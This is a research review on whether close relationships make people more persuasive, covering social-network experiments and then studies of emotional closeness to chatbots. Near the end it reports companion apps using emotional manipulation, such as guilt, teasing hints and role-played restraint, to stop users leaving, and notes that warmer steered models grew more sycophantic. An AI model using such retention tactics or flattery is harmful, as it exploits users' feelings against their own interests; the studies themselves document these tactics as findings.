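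Similarity between friends can look like influence even when there is none. Suppose half of all people love rich food, and people befriend only those who share their taste. Over a few years, 30% of the food lovers and 10% of the others become obese, and nobody influences anyone. If someone's friend has become obese, there is a 75% chance that both of them are food lovers, so the person's own risk is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10%, or 25%. If the friend hasn't become obese, the risk is about 19%. People with an obese friend are therefore one-third more likely to become obese themselves, entirely because of how people chose their friends.

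Shalizi and Thomas proved that this problem is general. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his hidden traits, and since similar people befriend each other, Joey's traits are a clue to Ian's. Ian's traits affect what he does next, so Joey's past behaviour will predict Ian's later behaviour whether or not Joey influences him. Adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't solve the problem, and neither does assuming that the variables are linearly related. Researchers need to measure either all the traits that affect the behaviour or all the traits that affect who becomes friends with whom, and they can rarely be sure that they have.

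Christakis and Fowler responded to this kind of objection by looking at one-sided friendships, in which Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob doesn't name Ann. If a new fast-food restaurant made both of them gain weight, it shouldn't matter who named whom. They found that people's weight followed the weight of friends they named much more than the weight of people who had only named them, which suggests influence. But Shalizi and Thomas found the same asymmetry in a simulated network where nobody influenced anybody. It can arise when the people named as friends differ in some hidden trait from those who name them, and the relationship between that trait and the outcome varies across the trait's range.

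Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher (2008) applied similar methods to American teenagers and found that acne, headaches and even height appeared to be contagious. When they adjusted for the teenagers' shared surroundings, these effects faded.

Friends may still affect each other's weight. Van Woerden, Hruschka and colleagues (2020), in *First-year college students' weight change is influenced by their randomly assigned roommates*, studied 104 students and found that a roommate's initial body mass index affected how a student's own changed. The sample was small, but random assignment kept the students' choice of friends from affecting the comparison. The more informative studies of close ties all do something similar.

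### Links on Facebook

The largest such experiment measured whether people reposted a web link, a trivial act. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Rosenn and colleagues (2012) took a random sample of 253 million Facebook users over seven weeks in 2010. For randomly chosen user-link pairs, Facebook hid all friends' posts of the link from the user's feed. For other pairs, it showed the posts as normal. Any difference in reposting between the two groups must come from seeing the posts.

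Users who could see a friend's link shared it 0.191% of the time, compared with 0.025% for users from whom Facebook had hidden it, so seeing the link made sharing about seven times as likely. Some of those who shared the link without seeing the friend's post had presumably found it on a website that both friends read, and others may have got it from the friend by email.

Among people who shared a link after a friend had, the median delay was 6 hours if they could see the friend's post and 20 hours if they couldn't. Researchers often take it as a sign of influence when one friend does something soon after another, but the 20-hour median shows that this can also happen by coincidence.

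Bakshy and colleagues measured closeness by how often two people had recently exchanged messages, commented on each other's posts, appeared in the same photograph or joined the same discussion. When a link was visible, users were 2.83 times as likely to share it if it came from a friend who had sent them three comments as they were if it came from a friend who had sent none. When the link was hidden, the ratio was 3.84. Closeness therefore predicted even more strongly who would have shared the link anyway, so the first ratio alone does not measure how much more influential close friends are.

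The effect of closeness on influence is the difference between close friends and weak ties in extra shares, meaning shares that would not have happened without the post. On average, seeing a link made sharing about seven times as likely. If that holds for weak ties, the two ratios imply that a close friend's post produced roughly 2.7 times as many extra shares as a weak tie's, so close friends were more influential, at least by this measure of closeness. The experiment randomised whether users saw a post, but not who their close friends were, so part of the difference may come from close friends posting links that suit the user better.

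Weak ties still accounted for most of the influence, because there were so many more of them. If they post nine out of every ten links in someone's feed, they cause 9 extra shares for about every 2.7 that close friends cause, which is over three-quarters of the total. In the actual experiment, weak ties also had more influence by a wide margin, even though Bakshy and colleagues counted a friend as close after a single interaction in three months. Weak ties were also more likely to bring people links they wouldn't have found for themselves, much as Granovetter had argued about news of jobs.

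### Getting friends to vote

Voting takes more effort than reposting a link, and official records show who voted. On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, about 60 million Facebook users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feed. It included an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 others, chosen at random, saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no reminder. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

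A reminder to vote raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points when it showed friends' faces, but had no measurable effect without them. This is some evidence that people respond to their friends, although the reminder didn't distinguish close friends from other contacts.

Bond and colleagues then looked at the friends of people who had seen the reminder. Because the reminder was randomly assigned, homophily couldn't explain any difference in whether those friends voted. The researchers classed the fifth of friendships with the most interaction on the site as close, which gave the average user about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend in the group that saw faces made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers detected no effect from other friends.

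Unlike voting itself, which spread detectably only through close friends, clicking the "I Voted" button also spread through other friends. Each close friend in that group raised a person's chance of clicking by 0.099 points, nine times the 0.011 points for each of their other friends. But people had so many other friends that these produced more clicks overall, about 886,000 against 559,000. Weak ties also had the larger total effect on link sharing.

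The statistician Andrew Gelman said of effects this small, "That sounds like zero to me." He told National Geographic, in *A 61 million person experiment on Facebook*, that news and political advertisements have effects on the same scale. But news and advertisements would have reached both groups about equally, so they can't easily explain the difference between them. Gelman's objection is stronger if it means that the effects are too small to matter. However, the effects are averages over everyone assigned to the treatment, including people who had already voted by post or logged in too late to vote, so the effect on those whom a friend could still have persuaded must be larger.

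The replication, *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), found smaller effects in the 2012 presidential election. It matched about 15 million users to voting records. The full treatment directly raised turnout by an estimated 0.24 percentage points, and each close friend assigned to see a banner with the reminder raised a person's turnout by about 0.10 points. One might have expected a larger effect per friend, because the study defined close friends more strictly, as the top tenth by interactions. But presidential campaigns leave fewer people still to mobilise, and the 2012 analysis included people who never logged in that day, both of which could have reduced the effects.

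Jones and colleagues tested ordinary feed stories reporting that a friend had voted separately from the banner. Assigning someone to see these stories had almost no effect on their close friends. This result fits poorly with the idea that a behaviour spreads automatically from friend to friend once it starts. The banner had a button and a link to polling places, which may have given people more to act on or talk about.

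### Under one roof

Counting Facebook comments doesn't show whether two people are spouses or colleagues. *Is Voting Contagious?* (Nickerson, 2008) reports two experiments on people who lived together. Canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or a talk about recycling. Nickerson then checked whether the other person voted.

The recycling talk was a placebo. People who open the door to canvassers differ from those who don't, and the people they live with may differ too. The people who heard the recycling talk and those who heard the voting appeal had all opened the door, so the only systematic difference between the two groups was what they heard. Nickerson found that 60% of the increase in voting passed to the other person in the household. If the appeal raised turnout by 10 points among people who answered the door, it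 would raise turnout by 6 points among the people they lived with.

That is a lot of influence from one housemate, and many of these pairs were probably couples. The influence doesn't seem to extend far beyond the household. In another field experiment, Betsy Sinclair, Margaret McConnell and Donald Green (2012) found that people affected turnout within their own household but found no effect on their neighbours.

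Nickerson's 60% also provides a check on the Facebook results. In 2010, the effect on each close friend (0.224 points) was 57% of the effect on the person who saw the reminder (0.39 points), and in 2012 the figure was about 42%. It seems unlikely that each of ten Facebook friends would be almost as responsive as someone who shares the user's home. Both Facebook ratios divide one imprecise estimate by another, so the true figures could be much lower. Users who were going to vote anyway may also have mentioned the reminder to friends, so the friends' extra votes may not have depended on the reminder changing the users' own behaviour.

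College roommates allow another test because universities can assign strangers to live together. In *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents*, Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez studied 225 pairs of first-year students at Florida State University who had chosen their building and room type but not each other. In the 2016 election, 73% of students voted if their roommate did and 61% if their roommate didn't. That gap was about as large as the one between students whose parents always voted and those whose parents never did, though the roommates had lived together for only three months.

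The evidence looks weaker after a stricter comparison. Students who pick the same building may already be alike, so Pietryka and Gomez compared real roommates with imaginary pairs of the same sex from the same type of room in the same hall. In 2016, real roommates were 3 percentage points more likely than the imaginary pairs to match in whether they voted, a difference that could well be chance. In 2018 the difference was 5 points, which is less likely to be chance. The test is somewhat too strict because some students had no possible substitute roommate in the data.

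### When a friend sends the campaign's message

The studies so far mostly show what happens after a friend has received a message. Campaigns have also asked people to message their own friends, which comes closer to comparing friends with strangers as persuaders.

Outvote, an app that helped people text their friends about voting, randomised part of its system before the 2018 American midterm elections. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Aaron Schein and others estimated that a text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among friends who received one because of the random assignment. The 95% interval was very wide, from 1.2 to 15.3 points.

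For comparison, *Is Door-to-Door Canvassing Effective in Europe?* reports that a review of 71 canvassing experiments found an average effect of about 2.5 points among people the canvassers reached. A text from a friend may therefore be three times as effective as a visit from a stranger, though the bottom of the range for texting is only half the canvassing figure. Outvote users also chose to install a political app and decided whom to contact, and they may have picked friends who were likely to respond.

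A later trial with less committed senders found a much smaller effect. During the 2022 Senate runoff in Georgia, canvassers stopped pedestrians and asked them to text five friends or relatives a reminder to vote. The households of those friends and relatives were randomly assigned to get the texts or not. Vote Rev Action Fund's *High traffic on-the-spot relational turnout* (2023) reports an increase in turnout of 0.51 percentage points. The fund ran the trial itself and called the method effective, but its p-value was 0.085 on a one-tailed test, meaning an increase at least this large would occur about one time in twelve if the texts had no effect. A two-tailed test, which also allows for the texts reducing turnout, would make the evidence weaker still. A text from a friend evidently doesn't guarantee much of an effect when a stranger on the street has just asked the friend to send it.

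### Roommates and political views

Persuading a friend to vote changes their behaviour, but most people persuaded this way already know who they prefer. Evidence on whether friends change political beliefs is much harder to find.

The most useful study followed 1,641 first-year students at two American universities in 2009 and 2010. Logan Strother and colleagues (2021) asked them before they arrived, and again the following spring, whether their politics were far left, liberal, middle-of-the-road, conservative or far right. The universities took account of preferences about such things as location and smoking when they assigned roommates (Ellwood, 2021, *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*), so the assignment wasn't fully random, but students hadn't picked each other for their politics.

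A roommate's views in August predicted a student's views in the spring, even after the researchers adjusted for the student's own initial views. A lecture or campus event could have made their spring answers alike by moving both students left, but it couldn't have affected what the roommate thought before arriving.

The effect was modest. Only 24% of students changed their answer. Times Higher Education's *Share a room and, in time, politics too* reports that, among students whose roommate had different politics, more than three-quarters gave the same answer both times, and of those who changed, more than three-quarters moved towards the roommate. Some of this movement would happen without any influence, because a student who starts at "far left" can move only towards a roommate with different politics. The analysis that adjusted for starting views is therefore better evidence.

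A five-option label can also miss changes of opinion on particular issues. Someone could change their mind about immigration or taxes after months of arguments and still tick "liberal". Nickerson's doctoral dissertation (2005) asked randomly assigned roommates at a private college about many separate questions, and the results were no stronger. Students' opinions at the end of the year depended mostly on their opinions at the beginning. He found roommate effects on only two political questions, their feelings about George W. Bush and about gay people. With so many questions, one or two results like these could be luck.

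*Neither influence nor selection* reports on two other student projects that tracked changes in friendships and political orientation. As the title suggests, the results give reason to doubt that friends' politics converge. But students in such projects choose their own friends, so the problem that Shalizi and Thomas described applies.

Some roommates become best friends and others barely speak, so an average over all of them may understate a close friend's influence. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* describes an earlier study of binge drinking among roommates who hadn't known each other before. They influenced each other's drinking overall, and the effect was stronger between those who considered themselves best friends than between those who weren't friends. That fits the idea that closeness adds influence. But although the roommates were assigned at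 random, they chose whether to become friends, perhaps partly because they liked drinking together, so homophily may explain some of the difference.

### Husbands and wives

Couples have the closest kind of relationship, and they usually agree about politics. But people choose their partners and may choose someone who already shares their views, so it is difficult to say how much of this agreement comes from living together.

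In *The Politics of Mate Choice* (2011), John Alford, Peter Hatemi and colleagues compared American couples who had been married for different lengths of time. Spouses resembled each other more in their political attitudes than in personality or physique. Long-married couples were only a little more alike than recently married ones, and the difference should have been much larger if influence were the main reason for the resemblance. Alford and colleagues concluded that people mostly marry those who already agree with them.

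This method is less reliable than an experiment. Couples may converge mostly before they marry, which a comparison by years of marriage would miss. Couples who disagree badly may also divorce, which would make spouses in the surviving marriages look more alike even if nobody changed their mind. Still, the result makes it hard to treat agreement between husbands and wives as a measure of persuasion.

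Nickerson's door-to-door experiments separate influence from partner choice, because homes were assigned at random to hear a message about voting. He suggested that such influence helps to explain why couples grow more similar over time. His findings don't really conflict with those of Alford and colleagues. One person can get another to vote without changing whom they vote for, and couples who chose each other for their shared politics have few political disagreements left.

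### Ten minutes with a stranger

A widely reported 2014 paper in *Science* appeared to show that a stranger on the doorstep could change people's minds about gay marriage, which would mean that persuasion on divisive subjects doesn't require a close relationship. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), the journal retracted the paper after its first author admitted falsifying some details. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had discovered problems with it while trying to repeat the work, and they then ran their own experiment.

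In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested a method now known as deep canvassing. In Miami, 56 canvassers knocked on doors unannounced. They asked voters for their views on a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked each voter to talk about a time when they were judged for being different, and encouraged them to see how that experience resembled what transgender people go through. The conversation lasted about ten minutes. A comparison group had a conversation about recycling instead, as in Nickerson's study.

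The 501 people who came to the door had already joined a seemingly unrelated series of opinion surveys, so Broockman and Kalla could track their views without mentioning the visit. Those who had the main conversation rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a "feeling thermometer", a scale of how warmly people feel towards a group. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The gain in acceptance from the conversation was still there three months later.

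Support for the law didn't differ between the groups in the first two follow-up surveys. A difference of 0.36 points on a seven-point scale appeared only in the third, after Broockman and Kalla had added a definition of "transgender" to the question. They thought many people in the comparison group had needed the definition, and had written down this expectation before running that survey. An opposing advertisement temporarily lowered support in both groups, but the effect of the conversation lasted.

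These people were willing to fill in repeated surveys and to open the door, so the general public might respond less. Larger trials did find smaller effects. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reported three experiments with 6,869 voters in seven American locations. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, and their conversations had no detectable effect. The same two researchers had earlier reviewed campaign contacts in general elections and found no detectable effect there either. When otherwise identical conversations also included a non-judgmental exchange of personal stories, attitudes improved by 0.08 SD, and the effect lasted at least four months. The other two experiments, about attitudes towards transgender people, found effects of 0.08 SD and, by phone, 0.04 SD.

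An effect of 0.08 SD is small, but it came entirely from strangers to the voter. Kalla and Broockman explain that people resist arguments because giving in means admitting a mistake and feeling manipulated. A story is harder to argue with, and a nonjudgmental listener makes reconsidering less embarrassing. Friends often tell each other stories and listen without judging, so some of the influence people attribute to friendship may come from the way friends talk.

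A later experiment, *Listen for a change?*, tested the effects of the story and the listening separately. In it, 1,485 Americans each had a video call of about ten minutes with a trained canvasser about unauthorised immigration. The experiment randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. The listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but it didn't make the story any more persuasive.

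This counts against the most intuitive explanation for why friends persuade us, that we believe people because we like them. Participants liked the persuader more but were no more likely to change their minds. However, ten minutes of good listening can't create the record of good advice that would make a friend a reliable source, or the fear of disappointing them, and a friend also has years to find the right story.

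### How much larger the effect is

Only some of these experiments allow a close tie to be set against a weaker one on the same outcome, or nearly the same.

| Outcome | Close tie | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposting a link (Bakshy and colleagues) | Friend who had sent three comments | Friend who had sent none | About 2.7 |
| Clicking "I Voted" (Bond and colleagues) | 0.099 points per close friend | 0.011 points per other friend | 9 |
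| Voting (Bond and colleagues) | 0.224 points per close friend | No effect detected from other friends | Unknown |
| Voting after contact (Schein and colleagues) | 8.3 points for a friend's text | About 2.5 points for a stranger's visit, from other experiments | About 3, very uncertain |

A single close friend seems to have between three and nine times the effect of a weaker contact on these small acts. The ratio for voting in the Facebook experiment could be higher, but it can't be usefully estimated because the effect of weaker contacts was too small to detect. Close friends also see each other more, know what the other cares about and can ask on election night whether they voted. None of the experiments held these things constant, so the figures don't isolate the effect of closeness.

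Reposting a link and turning out to vote are also poor guides to persuasion, because people usually have nothing against doing either. A reminder may be enough, and friends are well placed to give one. Changing someone's mind about immigration means overcoming a view they already hold, and there the evidence on close ties is thin. Students who lived together for most of a year moved slightly towards each other in how they labelled their politics on a five-point scale, while strangers with a good story shifted attitudes towards a particular group in ten minutes. These results can't be compared directly, because a political identity is probably harder to change than a feeling about one group. Finding out what the relationship adds would take an experiment in which a friend and a stranger make the same case on the same disputed question to similar people, and none of these studies did that.

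## How a chatbot becomes a close contact

A chatbot can influence people through a close relationship only if they come to feel close to it. Researchers have tested whether people do, mostly with paid volunteers who hadn't been looking for an AI friend and who used the software for a few hours at most, so these trials cover only the start of a relationship. Almost everything known about long or intense attachments comes from people who sought them out.

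### What makes people feel close to software

One quick way to make two strangers feel close is to have them take turns answering increasingly personal questions. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used this method by text with 492 university students in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Each student read a partner's answers, which had been written beforehand by either other students or Google's language model PaLM 2. PaLM 2 generated several fictional students and their answers.

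Students who thought their partner was human felt closer to that partner after reading an AI's answers to personal questions than after reading real people's answers. The AI had no such advantage in small talk. Kleinert and colleagues think its answers worked better because they revealed more, as measured by how many words were about the self, feelings or other people. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* quotes their finding that students also disclosed more about themselves to the AI.

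The partner's answers in this experiment were written in advance, so nobody reacted to what a student wrote. Confiding apparently produced some closeness even though no one was listening and the AI's memories were fictional. Students who knew their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but they still developed some closeness.

A chatbot's manner also affects how close people feel to it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), the warmest version of a chatbot scored 0.76 points higher on felt closeness than the least warm, and the most competent scored 0.41 points higher than the least competent. Competence can therefore contribute to a bond without extra warmth, which is roughly how Barnes expected her assistant bot to win people over.

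*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot's memory affects how close people feel to it. For 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days, 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day. Changes in closeness over the five days owed more to repeated use than to either kind of personalisation. However, participants were randomly assigned only to different kinds of memory. All of them used the chatbot repeatedly, so there was no comparison group for the effect of repetition.

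None of these trials varied how available the chatbot was, so the evidence on availability comes from users' own accounts. Young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) said they became more invested because their AI partner was always there, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a similar attraction, in which users feel understood without the explaining, listening and risk that this normally takes between people.

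### Turning warmth up and down

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment on a chatbot's manner. The researchers aimed to vary relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment, while changing as little else as possible.

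Kirk and colleagues controlled how warm or cold the chatbot was by changing the model's internal calculations, because users can talk a chatbot out of written instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked for the opposite manner, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before producing the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers multiply by a strength λ and add to the model's numbers at one layer. The researchers found the vector using about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.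 With the vector applied, asking the model for a different manner moved it by less than 0.25 points.

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which is well behind today's leading assistants. The trial used five intensities (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1). The model behaved as usual at 0, more warmly at positive values and more coldly at negative ones. In a preliminary study of 297 people, it seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. It also became more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users or flatter them, and its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. Some of the apparent effects of warmth may therefore come from agreement.

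In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five intensities and to either emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or debates about UK policy. They also randomised whether the model had a memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers didn't randomise who joined which study, so comparisons between one session and four weeks are less reliable than comparisons within either study.

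### Four weeks with a warm chatbot

The table gives differences in average ratings on scales from 0 to 100. The first column of results compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, and the second compares emotional with political topics.

| Rating | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No clear difference |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | No clear difference | −4.3 |
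| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The AI's warmth had its largest effect on whether people saw it as a friend, although on average they still placed it closer to a tool. The topic of conversation had more effect than warmth on how much people relied on the AI and how comfortable they felt sharing with it. Even a fairly cold assistant may therefore become a confidant if people bring it their personal problems.

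Comfort with sharing was high in every condition, averaging 68 out of 100, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. The comfort score doesn't measure how much people revealed.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate intensity, λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They used GPT-4.1 to grade 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already on the warm side and not far from the setting people liked best.

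In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. People tired slightly of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. People also felt less understood over time in all conditions, with ratings falling by an average of 1.7 points a week.

Separation distress rose instead. The researchers asked people each week how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all conditions, with most of the rise in the final week, when people were about to lose access. They may have become more attached, but the question also meant something different once there was no next week. Distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose faster with warmer versions, though that result only just reached statistical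 significance.

At the end, people could leave at once or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. Some may have just been polite, but those who said goodbye reported much more separation distress than those who left, at 66 points against 36. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after four weeks as after a single session.

People can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as happens in addiction. Kirk and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in 23% of participants, whose enjoyment fell while their separation distress rose. For 45%, both rose. Compared with a cold chatbot, a warm one produced about one extra case of the first pattern for every 23 people. Warm emotional conversations produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with cold political ones. These categories depend only on whether each person's trend went up or down, so even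 a slight change counts, and the pattern falls far short of a diagnosis of dependence.

Warm versions of the chatbot briefly improved people's mood but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health after a month (0.00 SD and 0.04 SD). People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. Everyone in these comparisons had talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether using one for a month is better than not using one.

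Memory again made little difference. People clearly noticed whether the model remembered earlier conversations, but memory moved their ratings only about 3 points towards "friend". Warmth could partly substitute for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed much more personalised than the cold ones.

### Replika against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. The Replika group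 did report a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the 65 respondents from the Replika group had kept using the app for at least a few days, compared with 62% of respondents from the word-game group. Only 6 of the 65 were still using Replika. This is fairly good evidence that most people who try a companion app don't form a lasting habit. However, the participants hadn't chosen Replika, and the researchers had asked them not to share sensitive information with it, which probably made it harder to grow close.

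People who began with a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), while general loneliness had almost no correlation with how humanlike it seemed. A few people also attributed mental states to the word games. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had more effect on their relationships with family and friends, usually for the better. But the researchers didn't randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, so this doesn't show that seeing it as humanlike caused the effect.

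Results with other chatbots are mixed. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku. The participants liked it less over time and didn't come to see it as a friend. In a later five-week study, researchers encouraged people to use modern chatbots for social and emotional conversations. These participants became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

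### People who already have a companion

The findings are different among people who chose a companion for themselves. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.ai, then invited some of them to chat once a week with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4.1. In the first week, 110 people took part, and 84 remained by the fourth. Participants rated the new chatbot each week on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion.

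After one conversation, many of the ratings were close to those for the person's own companion, which suggests that people brought their expectations to it. The gap widened in the second week and began to narrow in the third. Hwang and colleagues conclude that within a month, after as few as four conversations, people can develop the kind of companionship with another chatbot that they have with their own AI.

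That conclusion is too strong. On relationship intensity, which included how irreplaceable the companion felt, the new chatbot was 0.92 points behind people's own companions in the first week and still 0.81 points behind in the fourth, on a seven-point scale. The gap in depth of disclosure narrowed more, from 0.96 to 0.54 points. Nearly a quarter of the participants had also dropped out, and if those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, average ratings could have risen without anyone growing fonder of it. Still, the quick start suggests that experienced users may bond with a new product more easily than newcomers would.

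Other studies of committed users find stronger attachments. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes research in which distressed and isolated Replika users became attached to the chatbot when it gave them emotional support and a sense of security. It also cites a 2026 survey in which more frequent users were more attached. Frequent use may create attachment, but attached people will also talk to their companion more.

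In a randomised trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano report that those who talked for longer were slightly lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The trial randomised what people talked about and whether they typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked more. Nobody has yet shown how much of heavy users' attachment the chatbot causes.

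### When users try to leave

Companies that sell subscriptions or advertising have a reason to prolong conversations, and users often say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded to these goodbyes. For each app, they ran 200 short conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the user's side, and sent a goodbye after four exchanges.

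| App | Goodbyes that met with emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Five companion apps tried to keep users from leaving in an average of 37.4% of their replies to goodbyes. The most common tactic was to make users feel that they were leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the AI, hinted at something it had yet to say, or described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, so they aren't inevitable in a companion.

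De Freitas and colleagues then tried the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, the averages were 3.60 messages and 98 seconds. When it begged them not to go, they were 0.93 messages and 42 seconds.

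Curiosity helped to explain why people responded to the hint. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic, as people told the companion off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effects. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, even after the character had grabbed them by the arm.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. Its effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on a bond, at least over such short periods, so these results are not evidence that attachment gives a chatbot power over its users. Guilt might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but that hasn't been tested.

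Some of the tactics could also drive customers away. In a final study, people who read the pleading or coercive messages said they would be more likely to stop using the app. The hint, which kept people longest, had no such effect, so companies have the least reason to give it up.

### How close is the tie?

These results allow a rough score on Granovetter's four components of tie strength.

| Component | What the evidence shows | Score |
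|---|---|---|
| Time | The AI is always available, but the trials lasted only a few hours in total | High for heavy users |
| Emotional intensity | Modest separation distress in the trials, stronger bonds among people who chose a companion | Usually modest, sometimes high |
| Mutual confiding | Users feel comfortable sharing, while the AI's own disclosures are invented | High on the user's side only |
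| Exchange of help | The user gets advice and support, but the AI needs little in return | Doubtful |

Some users try to give something back. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions lead people to look after them as well as seek comfort from them. This may make the relationship feel mutual, but there is no good evidence that the software benefits. A chatbot's help is also weaker evidence of loyalty than a friend's, because the chatbot gives up nothing by answering another question, while a friend who helps someone move house may give up a weekend.

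The larger difference between a companion and a human friend, which the four components don't cover, is that the user's friends usually don't know the companion, so they can't back up what it says.

Mutual friends can also contradict someone. If a friend gives a misleading account of a quarrel, another person who was there may correct it, and a friend who keeps giving bad advice may lose the group's respect. A companion has only the user's side of the story and no standing in the group to lose. Many of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* felt ashamed of dating an AI, and people who hide such a relationship give their friends no chance to question what the companion tells them. Their companion has no mutual friends to support it either, but the lack of anyone to contradict it could matter more.

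## Does a closer relationship make a chatbot more persuasive?

Some people grow close to a chatbot, but that doesn't show that closeness makes them easier to persuade. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a closer or more distant relationship with a chatbot, have it make the same arguments to everyone, and measure how strongly they hold a contested belief some weeks later.

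*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) shows why random assignment matters. People talked to a chatbot that was raising money for charity, and each extra point of closeness they felt was associated with an extra €1.00 in donations. Closeness may have made them more generous, but generous people may also warm to a fundraiser more quickly, or a moving appeal could increase both closeness and donations.

The arguments have to match because changing a chatbot's manner usually also changes what it says. The delay helps separate a real change of mind from politeness towards a chatbot people have come to like.

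The trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to this design. About half of the people in the four-week version (999) debated UK policies with the chatbot. They chose from 25 topics, the chatbot argued in favour of the policy, and they rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Every week, participants also discussed a moral dilemma with the chatbot, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The trial randomised warmth and measured opinions on contested issues, but the paper leaves the persuasion results to a separate manuscript. A limited search found no published version of those results, and no other trial that meets all three conditions.

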